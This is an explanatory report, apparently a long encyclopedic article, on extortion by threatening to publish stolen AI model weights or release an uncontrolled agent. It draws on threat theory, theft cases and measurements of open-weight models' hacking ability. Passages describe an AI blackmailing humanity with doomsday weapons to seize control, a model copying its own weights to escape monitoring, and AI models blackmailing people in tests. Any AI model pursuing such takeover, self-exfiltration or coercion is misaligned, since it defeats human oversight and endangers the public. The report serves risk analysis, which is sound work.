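# Extortion by threatening to release or use a dangerous AI system

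## What does it mean to extort with an AI system?

A person or group that controls a capable AI system, or a stolen copy of one, could demand money or concessions and threaten to release or use the system if refused. Writers on AI risk have mentioned this possibility since at least 2018, though mostly in passing. Much more has been written about two related subjects, the protection of AI systems against theft and the theory of threats.

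In a hypothetical case, a company is withholding a new AI model it trained because its tests showed that the model gives real help to people trying to break into computer networks. Intruders copy the model from the company's servers. A week later they write to the directors, attach a fragment of the copied files as proof, and threaten to put the whole model on a public file-sharing site unless they receive $20 million within ten days. The company still has its own copy and could continue doing business. Publication would do the most harm to people with no connection to the company or the intruders. Once the company has refused to pay, the intruders earn nothing by publishing the model.

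The intruders copied the model's weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could respond to AI-related threats, relies on a judgement by Nevo and colleagues that a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost in some cases, though not all. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, slightly overstates the case. It describes the weights as in effect one computer file in the developer's lab, and treats access to that file as equivalent to having trained the model, minus a bill of hundreds of millions of dollars. Whoever has the weights still needs enough computing power to run them. The intruders may have none, but publishing the weights would make them available to everyone who has enough.

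Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which makes them open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to these closed models. Most of the worry about theft concerns frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, and stolen weights would pose similar risks to open weights but potentially without any of the mitigations. A developer can prepare a model before publishing it, but a thief would release whatever was on the server. According to the same report, no publicly confirmed theft of model weights was known as of December 2025.

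Extortion means demanding money or concessions by threatening a harm that the extortionist would otherwise have no reason to cause. The target is the party that receives the demand, which need not be the party that would suffer the harm. Blackmail is extortion by threatening to reveal damaging information, although some authors use the word for extortion in general. The intruders would have been blackmailing the company if they had threatened to publish embarrassing emails about its safety tests. Weights are also information, but the harm from releasing them comes from someone running them and hardly depends on what they reveal about the company.

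Strictly, a ransom is a payment for the return of a captive person or thing. The $20 million demand does not quite fit this definition, because the company would be paying for a promise not to publish. The company has nothing to get back, and the intruders can keep a copy whatever they promise.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an undated essay on how threats work, illustrates extortion with a simple example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, Alice ends up with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses and she presses it, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. If he refuses and she doesn't press it, both keep their $10,000. Once Bob has refused, Alice is $500 better off not pressing the button, so whether her threat works depends largely on whether Bob believes she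 would press it anyway.

This resembles ordinary bargaining in that both parties prefer payment to the button being pressed, just as a buyer and a seller both prefer a deal to no deal. The essay distinguishes the two using a "default option", roughly what each party would do if it were just pursuing its own ends. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default, whereas extortion threatens to leave one of them worse off. Carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too, or at least no better off. The essay concedes that the notion of a default is vague, which becomes a problem when someone has to identify the default in a particular case.

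### Threats, warnings, offers and sales

A warning also tells someone about a coming harm, but the speaker is not arranging the harm to apply pressure. A consultant who tells a company that its servers are badly protected and that criminals will get in is giving a warning. Suppose instead that an employee tells the directors she will give the test results to the newspapers if they launch the model next month. If she thinks the public ought to know and would go to the newspapers anyway once the model is out, she is describing what she will do, and the directors can plan around it. If she chose the newspapers because the directors fear them, she is making a threat. Her words are the same in both cases, so the only test is whether she would still go to the newspapers if she knew that this could not influence the directors, and they are badly placed to find out.

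Offers are difficult to classify because a party can ask for money to stop doing something it was going to do anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* discuss an account that counts this as coercion. In the example, Jones disapproves of Smith's television habits, and Smith proposes to change them for a fee. Similarly, an AI company might plan, for ordinary commercial reasons, to publish the weights of a powerful model, then propose to drop the plan if a government that dislikes it pays a subsidy. The proposal would leave the government better off than the default, so by the definition above it is an offer, even if an unattractive one. It becomes extortion if the company made the plan, or made it more reckless, because it expected somebody to pay it to withdraw the plan.

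When someone proposes a sale, it can be unclear what baseline to use in deciding whether the proposal is a threat. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that the philosopher Robert Nozick used the normal course of events, so that a person makes a threat by proposing to make an action turn out worse for someone than it ordinarily would. Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices also leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making a poorer offer. The same is true of an AI company that triples its subscription price. A thief with a copy of the company's model weights is harder to classify. If he tells the developer that a foreign buyer will pay $15 million, and that the developer can have the files and his silence for $20 million, he can present the proposal as an auction, because he has a good reason to sell to the foreign buyer if the developer declines.

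Whether a thief who offers to sell a stolen model back to its developer is committing extortion depends on what the offer is compared with. Just after the theft, the default is a sale to the highest bidder, so the offer only gives the developer a chance to bid. But the developer had sole control of the model before the theft, and compared with that, any proposal from the thief leaves it worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a family of accounts, including Alan Wertheimer's, that use a "moralized" baseline, which broadly means comparing a proposal with what the other party has a right to expect. These accounts favor the comparison with the situation before the theft. That also seems more sensible here, because otherwise the thief's demand would stop being extortion as soon as there was another buyer.

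The developer may respond with its own threat, such as spending whatever it takes to put the thieves in prison. *Factors of extortion scenarios* classes this as retaliation because it depends on the other side having done something harmful first. According to the essay, people tolerate retaliation and condemn extortion because most parties are worse off in a world where extortion works, while the prospect of retaliation can keep people cooperating.

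### Four kinds of leverage

An extortionist can use an AI system to make four kinds of threat: to publish the model's weights, to release an uncontrolled agent, to attack the target with the system, or to lock the owner out of its own system.

Publishing a model's weights takes one upload and can't be undone, because copies soon sit on computers that neither the extortionist nor the developer controls. The harm comes from what strangers then do with the model. Some of it falls only on the developer, since rivals can download for free a model that was very expensive to make. An extortionist can therefore pressure a company by threatening to release a model that endangers nobody, much as with any stolen trade secret. When the model is dangerous, the developer also has to consider the public, and governments have a reason to get involved.

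An extortionist can also threaten to start an AI agent and give up the means of stopping it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, running programs or sending messages without a person approving each one. Carrying out this threat is harder than publishing a model's weights because it requires computing power, and the extortionist may suffer from the result along with everyone else. *AI Emergency Preparedness* describes a similar scenario, in which a state steals the weights of a very powerful model and deploys it before proper safeguards are in place, causing widespread loss of control. The state in that scenario wants superpower status and makes no ransom demand. People use "release" for both publishing weights and starting an uncontrolled agent, so it helps to specify which is meant each time.

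An extortionist who uses the AI system to attack the target keeps control of the system throughout. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, gives two examples: threatening to reveal private information found by AI surveillance tools, and hacking someone's AI agent to limit its resources or its ability to operate. The survey adds that if AI improves attacks without a matching improvement in defence, this sort of conflict could require fewer resources and become more widespread, and perhaps harder to detect. The extortionist can also start with a small attack, stop when the target pays, and return the following year.

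An extortionist can hold an AI system hostage by locking its owner out. This works like ransomware, which is software that keeps people from their own data or systems until they pay a fee. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a philosophical paper on how AI systems can help or wrong people, uses ransomware as an example of coercion. A hospital that relies on an AI system could lose access to it this way. This is ransom in the strict sense, because the harm begins before the demand and payment is supposed to end it. The extortionist can do this without a copy of the model, even if the model isn't dangerous.

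This report focuses on threats to publish weights or release an agent. In both cases, the AI system itself is the danger, the harm can spread far beyond the party that receives the demand, and nobody can undo the release. Attacks on a target and lockouts are closer to the cyber extortion that police and insurers already deal with, so the report uses them mostly as evidence about how extortionists and their targets behave.

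### Where the idea comes from

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) takes the idea of global blackmail from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who suggested in 1959 that an adversary could build a doomsday weapon for that purpose. Nobody is known to have built one. The article has a table that sorts possible AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the catastrophe. One entry, "Doomsday weapon for global blackmail", is in the column for AI aligned with malevolent humans, which is roughly what an extortionist with an obedient system would have. But the entry is in the row for the "treacherous turn", the moment when an AI rebels against its creators, and that doesn't fit an AI that obeys its malevolent owners.

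Turchin and Denkenberger describe a case in which the AI itself is the blackmailer. A "young" AI, somewhat above human level but not yet all-powerful, might build doomsday weapons and use them to blackmail humanity into giving it control of the world. They add that even a benevolent AI might do this if it simply added up harms and benefits. Let *p* be the probability that the blackmail succeeds, *V* the value the AI places on victory, and *L* the loss it assigns to human extinction. The gamble looks worthwhile whenever *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. They consider an AI that ends up exterminating humanity in 99% of cases. With *p* at 0.01, the condition holds if the AI values victory at more than 99 times the loss, and an AI whose values have no upper limit could easily value it that highly.

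This argument applies poorly to human extortionists, because a gang that wants $20 million has a limited goal and its members would die in the catastrophe too. The same article describes a conflict between two AIs that is much more relevant. An unfriendly AI might threaten a friendly one by planning to release a virus that kills all humans. The threat works only because the friendly AI cares about people, so its concern makes them a target for an opponent that would otherwise have ignored them. A conscientious developer or government is vulnerable in the same way when the harm would fall on the public.

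*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) treats extortion as one motive for mass destruction. Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology may at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless states become far better at preventing destructive acts by individuals and by other states. As an illustration, he imagines a history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He lists extortionists among those who would destroy cities, along with nihilists, revanchists and people who just want to see what happens. He also gives "some extortion plot" as one of several reasons a randomly chosen person might set off such a bomb, along with hatred, revenge and delusion. A note cites a real precedent, in which hackers disabled city services as a method of extortion, but Bostrom expects far fewer people to be willing to use nuclear weapons, or threaten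 to, than to engage in malicious hacking.

Bostrom says little else about extortion by individuals. (In another note, he mentions that a state that had used nuclear weapons might find it easier to coerce third parties afterwards, having shown that it was willing to use them.) The brevity makes sense because he is asking whether anyone will use the means of mass destruction if very many people have them, and a destroyed city counts the same whatever the motive. But the motive matters a great deal to anyone who receives a demand. Bostrom's hardest cases are the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves and whom no punishment deters. Someone who wants to be paid usually also wants to be alive and free to spend the money, so punishment may deter them.

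Very little has been written specifically about the AI scenario. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives coercion and extortion one short paragraph, and neither of its examples involves releasing a model. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, groups the catastrophes that people could cause with advanced AI under war, totalitarianism, decay and "non-anthropocentric disasters", with no category for extortion. *Certified Safe* and *AI Emergency Preparedness* are mainly concerned with theft by a foreign state that wants to use the model itself. *Factors of extortion scenarios* is useful on threats, but its working example is Alice's button. Searching for "AI blackmail" doesn't help much either, because the phrase often refers to tests in which the models themselves blackmail people, such as those described in a Lawfare article. Most of the evidence on whether a demand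 like the one for $20 million could succeed therefore comes from related cases involving stolen data, stolen hacking tools and nuclear threats.

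## Has anyone tried it?

As of November 2026, there is no public case of anyone demanding a ransom over the weights of a frontier model, but there are news reports of related crimes. For example, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes ransomware that attacks model files on the victim's own machines.

This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A developer that received such a demand would have reasons to keep quiet whether or not it paid, and a thief who was bluffing would leave little trace. But thousands of people would notice if a frontier model's weights appeared on a file-sharing site. The evidence that nobody has carried out the threat is therefore stronger than the evidence that nobody has made it.

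Four cases come close. In 2026 a criminal group offered to sell an AI company's code back to it, and intruders broke into a firm that runs AI models for thousands of businesses. In 2022 another group threatened to publish the chip designs of Nvidia, whose processors most AI developers use. The closest precedent, which doesn't involve AI, began in 2016, when an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers started advertising hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

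| Case | What the intruders had | Demand | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, 2026 | About 450 folders of internal code, by their own account | $25,000, from Mistral or anyone else | Mistral confirmed a breach and said the data was not core code | Unclear |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Customers' keys and datasets, incomplete model weights | None made public | Fireworks told customers and police | Further breaches at customers |
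| Nvidia, 2022 | Source code, chip designs, staff passwords | Money and changes to products | No public concession | Partial leak, later convictions |
| NSA, 2016–2017 | Hacking tools | Bitcoin, from anyone | Warning to Microsoft | Publication, then attacks costing billions |

### An AI company's code for $25,000

TeamPCP is a criminal group that tampers with widely used free software to steal passwords and access keys from programmers who install it. In May 2026 one of these attacks reached Mistral AI, a French developer that publishes some of its models and keeps others closed. Within days, an account using TeamPCP's name advertised about 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories. According to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, the post described roughly 5 gigabytes of material on training, testing and future projects. The post listed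 dozens of plausible repository names but included no sample files or other proof.

TeamPCP wanted $25,000 for the Mistral files and was willing to negotiate. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and said it would give everything away on criminal forums if nobody bought the files within a week. CNews' Russian report, *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ*, adds that the group offered to delete the files if Mistral paid.

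TeamPCP could present this as an ordinary sale, like the thief who invites a developer to bid for its own stolen model. Giving the files away after a week is harder to explain commercially, because it earns nothing. It makes sense mainly as a way to pressure Mistral, or buyers who might otherwise wait for the price to fall. The group may also have wanted to build its reputation so that the next company would take a similar deadline more seriously.

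Mistral told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a code management system and briefly contaminated some of the software packages Mistral distributes to developers. It said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and the attack had not reached its hosted services, its users' data or its research and testing environments. In its security advisory, Mistral (2026) traced the incident to one developer's device and reported no impact on its global infrastructure. It closed the investigation on May 14, days before TeamPCP's deadline.

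TeamPCP didn't claim to have any model weights, and the archive was probably too small to contain those of a large model. Weights commonly take two bytes each, so 5 gigabytes would hold 2.5 billion of them, whereas Mistral's largest models have well over a hundred billion. Press reports don't establish whether anyone bought the files or whether TeamPCP published them when the week ran out, so the case shows that criminals will make this kind of offer to an AI company but not whether it works.

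The same campaign also reached two OpenAI employees' systems, which had access to a limited set of the company's internal code. CNews reports that the attackers took some login credentials but mentions no demand for money in that case.

### A breach with no public demand

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for businesses. On October 6, 2026, it found that an intruder was using its internal credentials. On October 24, an intruder, possibly a different one, got in through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's two public bulletins. In the first, Fireworks reported no evidence that anyone had reached its customers' models or datasets. In the second, on November 9, it said the intruder had reached datasets, stored keys and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts.

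Those incomplete weights are the closest thing to stolen weights in any of these cases, but they would probably be of little use for extortion. Fireworks specialises in open models, so many of the models on its machines are likely to be customers' adapted versions of models anyone can download. Publishing one might embarrass the customer or help its competitors, but it would add little to what the public can already do, and an incomplete copy might not run at all.

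No ransom demand has become public, and da Costa reports in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor* that no criminal group has publicly claimed responsibility. Fireworks linked the early October breach to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to AI models. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company has not said who was behind the October 24 breach.

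Thieves who sell stolen access have a good reason not to demand a ransom, because their business lasts only until the owner notices, and a demand would alert the owner immediately. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Google investigators who saw stolen access run up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and as much as $1 million at some organizations before the victims shut it off. Those are the victims' bills, and the thieves presumably earn much less by reselling the access at a discount.

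The breach also spread to Fireworks' customers. Uber reported that an intruder had used the vendor's credentials to read drivers' license data. The coding company Cursor said that a key it had given Fireworks gave access to other credentials, and that someone used these to plant a tampered extension, which Cursor's servers distributed for about 11 hours. David cautions that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all of these incidents. Ordinary data extortionists threaten to publish records like the license data, so a private demand to Fireworks or one of its customers remains possible.

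### Demanding a change to the product

In February 2022 a group calling itself Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and claimed to have copied about a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed on March 1 that the intruders had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information and had begun leaking it.

Lapsus$ wanted changes to Nvidia's products as well as money. Nvidia had deliberately made some of its graphics cards slow at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave more of them for gamers. Lapsus$ demanded that the company remove this limit. It then gave Nvidia until March 4 to make its graphics card drivers permanently open source, and threatened to publish the design files for the company's recent chips if it refused. The group also advertised a way around the mining limit for about $1 million.

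Nvidia made no public concession and said it expected no disruption to its business. Lapsus$ had already published part of what it took, including digital certificates that identify Nvidia as the maker of a program, and other criminals soon used these to disguise malicious software. Lapsus$ doesn't seem to have published the complete chip designs. British police arrested seven young people that month in an investigation of the group, and in 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in its hacks.

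Nvidia later took two steps similar to what Lapsus$ had demanded, but apparently for other reasons. In May 2022 it published the source code for part of its Linux driver, which it had probably started preparing long before the theft. That autumn it lifted the mining limit, which no longer had a purpose because Ethereum had stopped using graphics cards for mining.

An extortionist could make similar demands of an AI developer, such as publishing a closed model or withdrawing one from sale. The extortionist wouldn't have to collect money and could see from the product whether the developer had complied. But the target of such a demand can't comply quietly. Nvidia would have had to explain to customers and shareholders why it had suddenly given away its driver code, and everyone would have learned that threatening the company works. We can learn less from the Nvidia case about danger to the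 public, because the chip designs were mostly of use to Nvidia's competitors.

### The Shadow Brokers

On August 13, 2016, the Shadow Brokers announced that they had tools belonging to the "Equation Group", the security company Kaspersky's name for a team of hackers that most experts linked to the NSA. They posted two encrypted archives, gave everyone the password to one as a sample, and offered the password to the other to the highest bidder. The sample was real and contained working tools for getting past firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a company's network. The manufacturer Cisco confirmed that one of them used a flaw it hadn't known about.

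The auction failed, probably in part because losing bidders would not get their money back and the group gave no closing date. The group promised to release more files to everyone if bids totaled one million bitcoins, then worth more than $500 million, but by early October it had received less than two bitcoins, or roughly $1,000. It then asked the public to raise a combined 10,000 bitcoins in return for the password. In December it put individual tools up for direct sale, and in January 2017 it offered a collection of Windows tools for 750 bitcoins, about $675,000. A few days later it announced its retirement, complaining that nobody was paying.

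None of these offers was straightforward extortion. The Shadow Brokers hadn't told the NSA to pay or see the tools published, and in the public fundraising a payment would have caused the release instead of preventing it. Still, the agency could see that the files might come out, and it could warn the companies whose products had the flaws the tools depended on, so that they could repair them. In May 2017 Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in the *Washington Post* that the NSA had used a Windows flaw for more than five years, then warned Microsoft about it after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a fix on March 14, 2017.

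The Shadow Brokers came out of retirement on April 8, when they published the password to the archive they had tried to auction, together with a complaint about President Trump's policies. On April 14 they published a set of Windows tools, also for free. One of these, EternalBlue, exploited the flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, but it still worked on the many computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix.

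On May 12 somebody else used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, ransomware that moved from computer to computer by itself. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services. The UK's National Audit Office estimated that the trusts had to cancel more than 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The attackers collected only around $140,000 in ransom, a tiny fraction of the cost to their victims.

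NotPetya followed on June 27. It started in Ukraine, where the attackers had hidden it in an update to accounting software, and spread to multinational companies including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It displayed a ransom note, but paying didn't bring the files back. Several Western governments attributed the attack to the Russian military. In 2018, Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

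The leak did not cause all of that, because NotPetya also collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to reach others, including some whose owners had installed Microsoft's fix. Its makers could probably have built something destructive without the NSA's tools. WannaCry depended much more on the leak, so it is a better measure of what publication alone can do.

Four days after WannaCry, the Shadow Brokers made an offer much closer to extortion. In a message advertising a monthly subscription to more stolen files, they said they would go silent permanently if a "responsible party" bought everything before they sold it to the public. By then everyone knew they would publish stolen files and had seen in WannaCry the damage that could follow. There is no public sign that anyone accepted, and the group stopped posting later that year. Its identity remains unknown, but many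 observers suspect it was a Russian intelligence operation that used the sales as cover, which would also explain why it put so little effort into them.

Matthew Rosenberg reported in the *New York Times* in February 2018 that American intelligence officers had tried to buy back stolen NSA tools. They paid a Russian intermediary $100,000 in Berlin as the first installment of a planned $1 million. He gave them files that the Shadow Brokers had already published and kept offering compromising material about Trump, and the Americans eventually broke off the deal. The CIA denied that anyone had cheated it out of the money. If the report is right, the buyers weren't sure that the seller had the tools, and a developer trying to buy back a copied model could easily have the same difficulty.

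The case resembles the release of a dangerous AI model in that the people who published the tools were not the people who did the damage, and most of the victims had no connection with either group or with the NSA. Nobody who might have paid the Shadow Brokers in 2016 could have worked out which hospitals or shipping companies were at risk.

But software flaws can be fixed, and that limited the damage. The Windows tools were released eight months after the first announcement, which gave Microsoft time to prepare a fix and careful users time to install it. If the main danger from a stolen model was hacking, its developer could use a similar delay to have its own copy look for flaws and report them to the companies concerned. The developer would have no comparable fix for a danger such as help with biological weapons. However, EternalBlue was a finished tool that criminals could use within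 weeks, whereas people who downloaded a stolen model would still have to work out how to do harm with it.

### What a low price shows

TeamPCP asked $25,000 for what it described as the internal work of a leading AI company. That low price isn't good evidence that stolen AI material is harmless or that extortionists will look elsewhere. Bidders in the Shadow Brokers' auction offered about $1,000 in total, yet within a year other tools from the same group had contributed to billions of dollars in damage. Buyers' offers depend on what they expect to gain and the risk that the seller is cheating them, not on the harm to everyone else.

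The Mistral price is also in line with what TeamPCP asked for other companies' code. About a week later, the group advertised internal code from GitHub, a service where many programmers store their work, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that GitHub was investigating. Hackread reported an asking price of $95,000 for about 3,800 repositories, or about $25 each, compared with about $56 each for Mistral's. Repositories vary so much in size and content that this is a very rough comparison, but it doesn't suggest that the group was selling AI code at a discount.

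TeamPCP asked Mistral for the same amount as it asked everyone else. An extortionist who thinks a company dreads publication should charge it more than a stranger would pay. The $20 million demand in the hypothetical case is 800 times what TeamPCP asked because the intruders expect the directors to be frightened. Perhaps TeamPCP thought Mistral had little to fear from a leak, which would fit the company's statement that the data was not core code. Or it may have wanted quick money and chosen a sum a company could pay without much discussion.

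Neither explanation is much help in estimating the price a thief would ask for the weights of a model that its developer had withheld as dangerous. Mistral already gives away the weights of some of its models, and TeamPCP was selling code that nobody had described as dangerous. Unlike the intruders in the hypothetical case, the group also offered no proof to a sceptical buyer.

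## Who could make the threat, and how much harm would a release do?

Extortion is not the most obvious use of a stolen model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee gives five reasons to take a frontier model's weights. A thief could remove the safeguards and misuse the model, sell it to a government, use it before it is public, or publish it in the belief that AI should be open to everyone. In the fifth case, the model steals its own weights by copying itself to computers that its developer doesn't monitor.

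The list in Banerjee's post doesn't include ransom, but that is weak evidence about what criminals would do, because Banerjee wrote the post in little more than an hour and mainly had states in mind. The list is still useful for identifying what a thief would give up by demanding a ransom, since the demand alerts the developer and rules out the options that depend on secrecy.

### The possible extortionists

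Criminal groups have fewer alternatives to demanding a ransom than other attackers do. Banerjee argues that thieves couldn't earn much by selling public access to a stolen model, because the developer has more computing power and lower costs, so it would undercut them. He thinks a government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but doubts that they would be worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He also assumes that the only buyers would be countries racing to build the most advanced AI. A gang may not know how to approach one, or may be afraid to, whereas the developer is easy to find and can recognize its own files.

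A gang with enough computing power could also secretly use the model to break into other companies and collect many ordinary ransoms instead of a single extraordinary one. But it would first have to get the weights, which Banerjee considers unlikely for less capable attackers unless AI comes to help attackers far more than defenders.

An insider, such as an employee or contractor, may already have access to the weights and may know which model frightened its testers. Insiders could want money, or they could want the company to cancel a launch or stop training new models. Their main problem is that few people can copy the weights of a frontier model, so investigators would start with a short list of suspects. Secretly selling the weights to a foreign government also carries heavy penalties, but it doesn't require telling the employer about the theft, as extortion does.

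Insiders with strong convictions are less likely to threaten publication than they might seem. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to exist probably wouldn't threaten to publish it, and would more plausibly threaten to reveal the test results. Someone who thinks all models should be open would just publish the weights, and might do so even if offered money. That isn't extortion as defined here, because the person had a reason to publish anyway.

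States are probably the most capable of stealing a model but the least likely to demand a ransom. Banerjee sees the most value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If a developer had a model that made its research five times faster, a country that was behind could run its own copy and catch up much more easily. The theft is most useful while it stays secret, because AI companies would tighten their security if they found out, and the state might get only one chance. Publishing the weights would expose the theft. Banerjee points out that a developer can train a model to respond to a secret phrase, then use the phrase to check whether a published model is its own. He expects states to avoid exposure because of the diplomatic consequences.

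A state with few advanced chips would gain less from running the model, so it might be more interested in using it to demand concessions, such as relief from sanctions. It could make the demand through a criminal group and deny any involvement, much as many observers suspect Russia did with the Shadow Brokers.

The developer already has the model, as well as the computing power and staff to run it, so it could threaten to start an uncontrolled agent more easily than any thief. It might want a subsidy, a government contract or an exemption from some law. But a developer earns its money by selling access to the model, and publishing it would let rivals take that business. Its directors' names and addresses are also known, and a government could prosecute them or seize the company's computers. A developer close to bankruptcy would have less to lose, but a financially secure one has safer ways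 to put pressure on a government, such as saying that it will move abroad.

### What publication adds

The harm to the public depends first on how far the stolen model is ahead of the open-weight ones that people can already download.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated this lead at four months, the average since January on its index of general ability. The best closed models were 8 points ahead on that index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

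In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made a similar comparison for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole computer networks, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

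Two closed models from April 2026, one of them Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not keep up with them. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and found that, like Mythos Preview, it was good at building complete attacks on its own. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in a test based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On that test, at least, an open-weight model had nearly caught up in about four months.

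Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in showing that open-weight ones are dangerous. Other measurements are less dramatic. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking but puts it six to seven months behind the closed ones. The gap also depends on which open-weight model is tested. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, far behind the best American models at developing attacks. A developer that wants to know what publication would add should therefore compare its model with the best open-weight model at the task it is worried about.

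Safeguards wouldn't reduce the harm much. AISI explains that publishing a model can't be undone, so the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. People who have the weights can also often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused only 6% of harmful requests. Kumari adds that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. A stolen closed model would probably be about as easy to alter, so the harm depends on what the model can do without its safeguards.

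Hardware is a more serious obstacle. Tom's Hardware says that running the altered GLM-5.3 at a workable level would take enormous computing power, which rules out most people with a home computer. Criminals could rent the computers, and the running costs can be low. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46. Anthropic's researchers had a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combine two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. But both figures use the prices of commercial services, and a reputable service would refuse to run a model known to be stolen.

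The obstacle also shrinks with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. Those are new, smaller models, however, and the stolen model would stay the same size.

### How much earlier would the harm come?

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones suggests a rough upper limit on the harm from a release. Suppose the model in the hypothetical case would help criminals do an extra $50 million of damage a month, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear in four months. (Both figures are invented.) If the intruders publish the stolen model today, they add at most $200 million of damage (4 × $50 million), because after four months criminals would have had the same help anyway. If the intruders wait three months before publishing, they add at most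 $50 million.

In general, the added harm from a release is at most *h* × *m*, where *h* is the extra damage per month and *m* is the number of months until someone publishes an equally capable model. The actual harm could be lower, since some criminals wouldn't have the hardware to run the model and news of the theft would alert defenders.

However, the extra damage is unlikely to be the same for each month of early publication, and could be much greater at the start of the four months than at the end. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and that they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If a thief had published the model in the first week, criminals could have looked for the same flaws while nearly all of them were still unrepaired. As with EternalBlue, a repair doesn't help until it reaches users. Epoch AI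 reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox repairs that were public but not yet installed on users' computers into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

The limit also gives the extortionist a reason to hurry. As open-weight models catch up with the stolen model, the developer has less to fear from its publication and other buyers have less reason to pay for it.

### When the limit fails

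The calculation assumes that somebody will publish an equally capable model, an assumption that has held up fairly well for hacking. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had made it pointless to debate withholding Mythos-class models, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 two months later.

It may not hold for other dangers. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. If a model gave real help with making biological weapons, the companies that publish open-weight models might all choose not to release one like it, or their governments might forbid it. *m* would then have no obvious limit. At the invented rate of $50 million a month, ten years of added harm would come to $6 billion, 30 times the earlier figure. A monthly average also describes this kind of danger poorly, because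 most months might pass without any harm and one might bring a pandemic.

The limit can also fail because the published gaps compare models that companies have released or announced, while a thief could steal one that is still secret. Suppose the stolen model is six months ahead of the best public model, which is itself four months ahead of the best open-weight model. Then *m* is ten months and the invented harm rises to $500 million. The theft of an internal model is therefore a bigger threat to developers than Epoch AI's and AISI's figures imply.

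Other companies could also use a stolen model to improve their own, by studying how it is built or training new models on its answers. Future open-weight models would then arrive sooner. The harm from publication would include some of the harm from those models, which the calculation leaves out.

### Models that developers have held back

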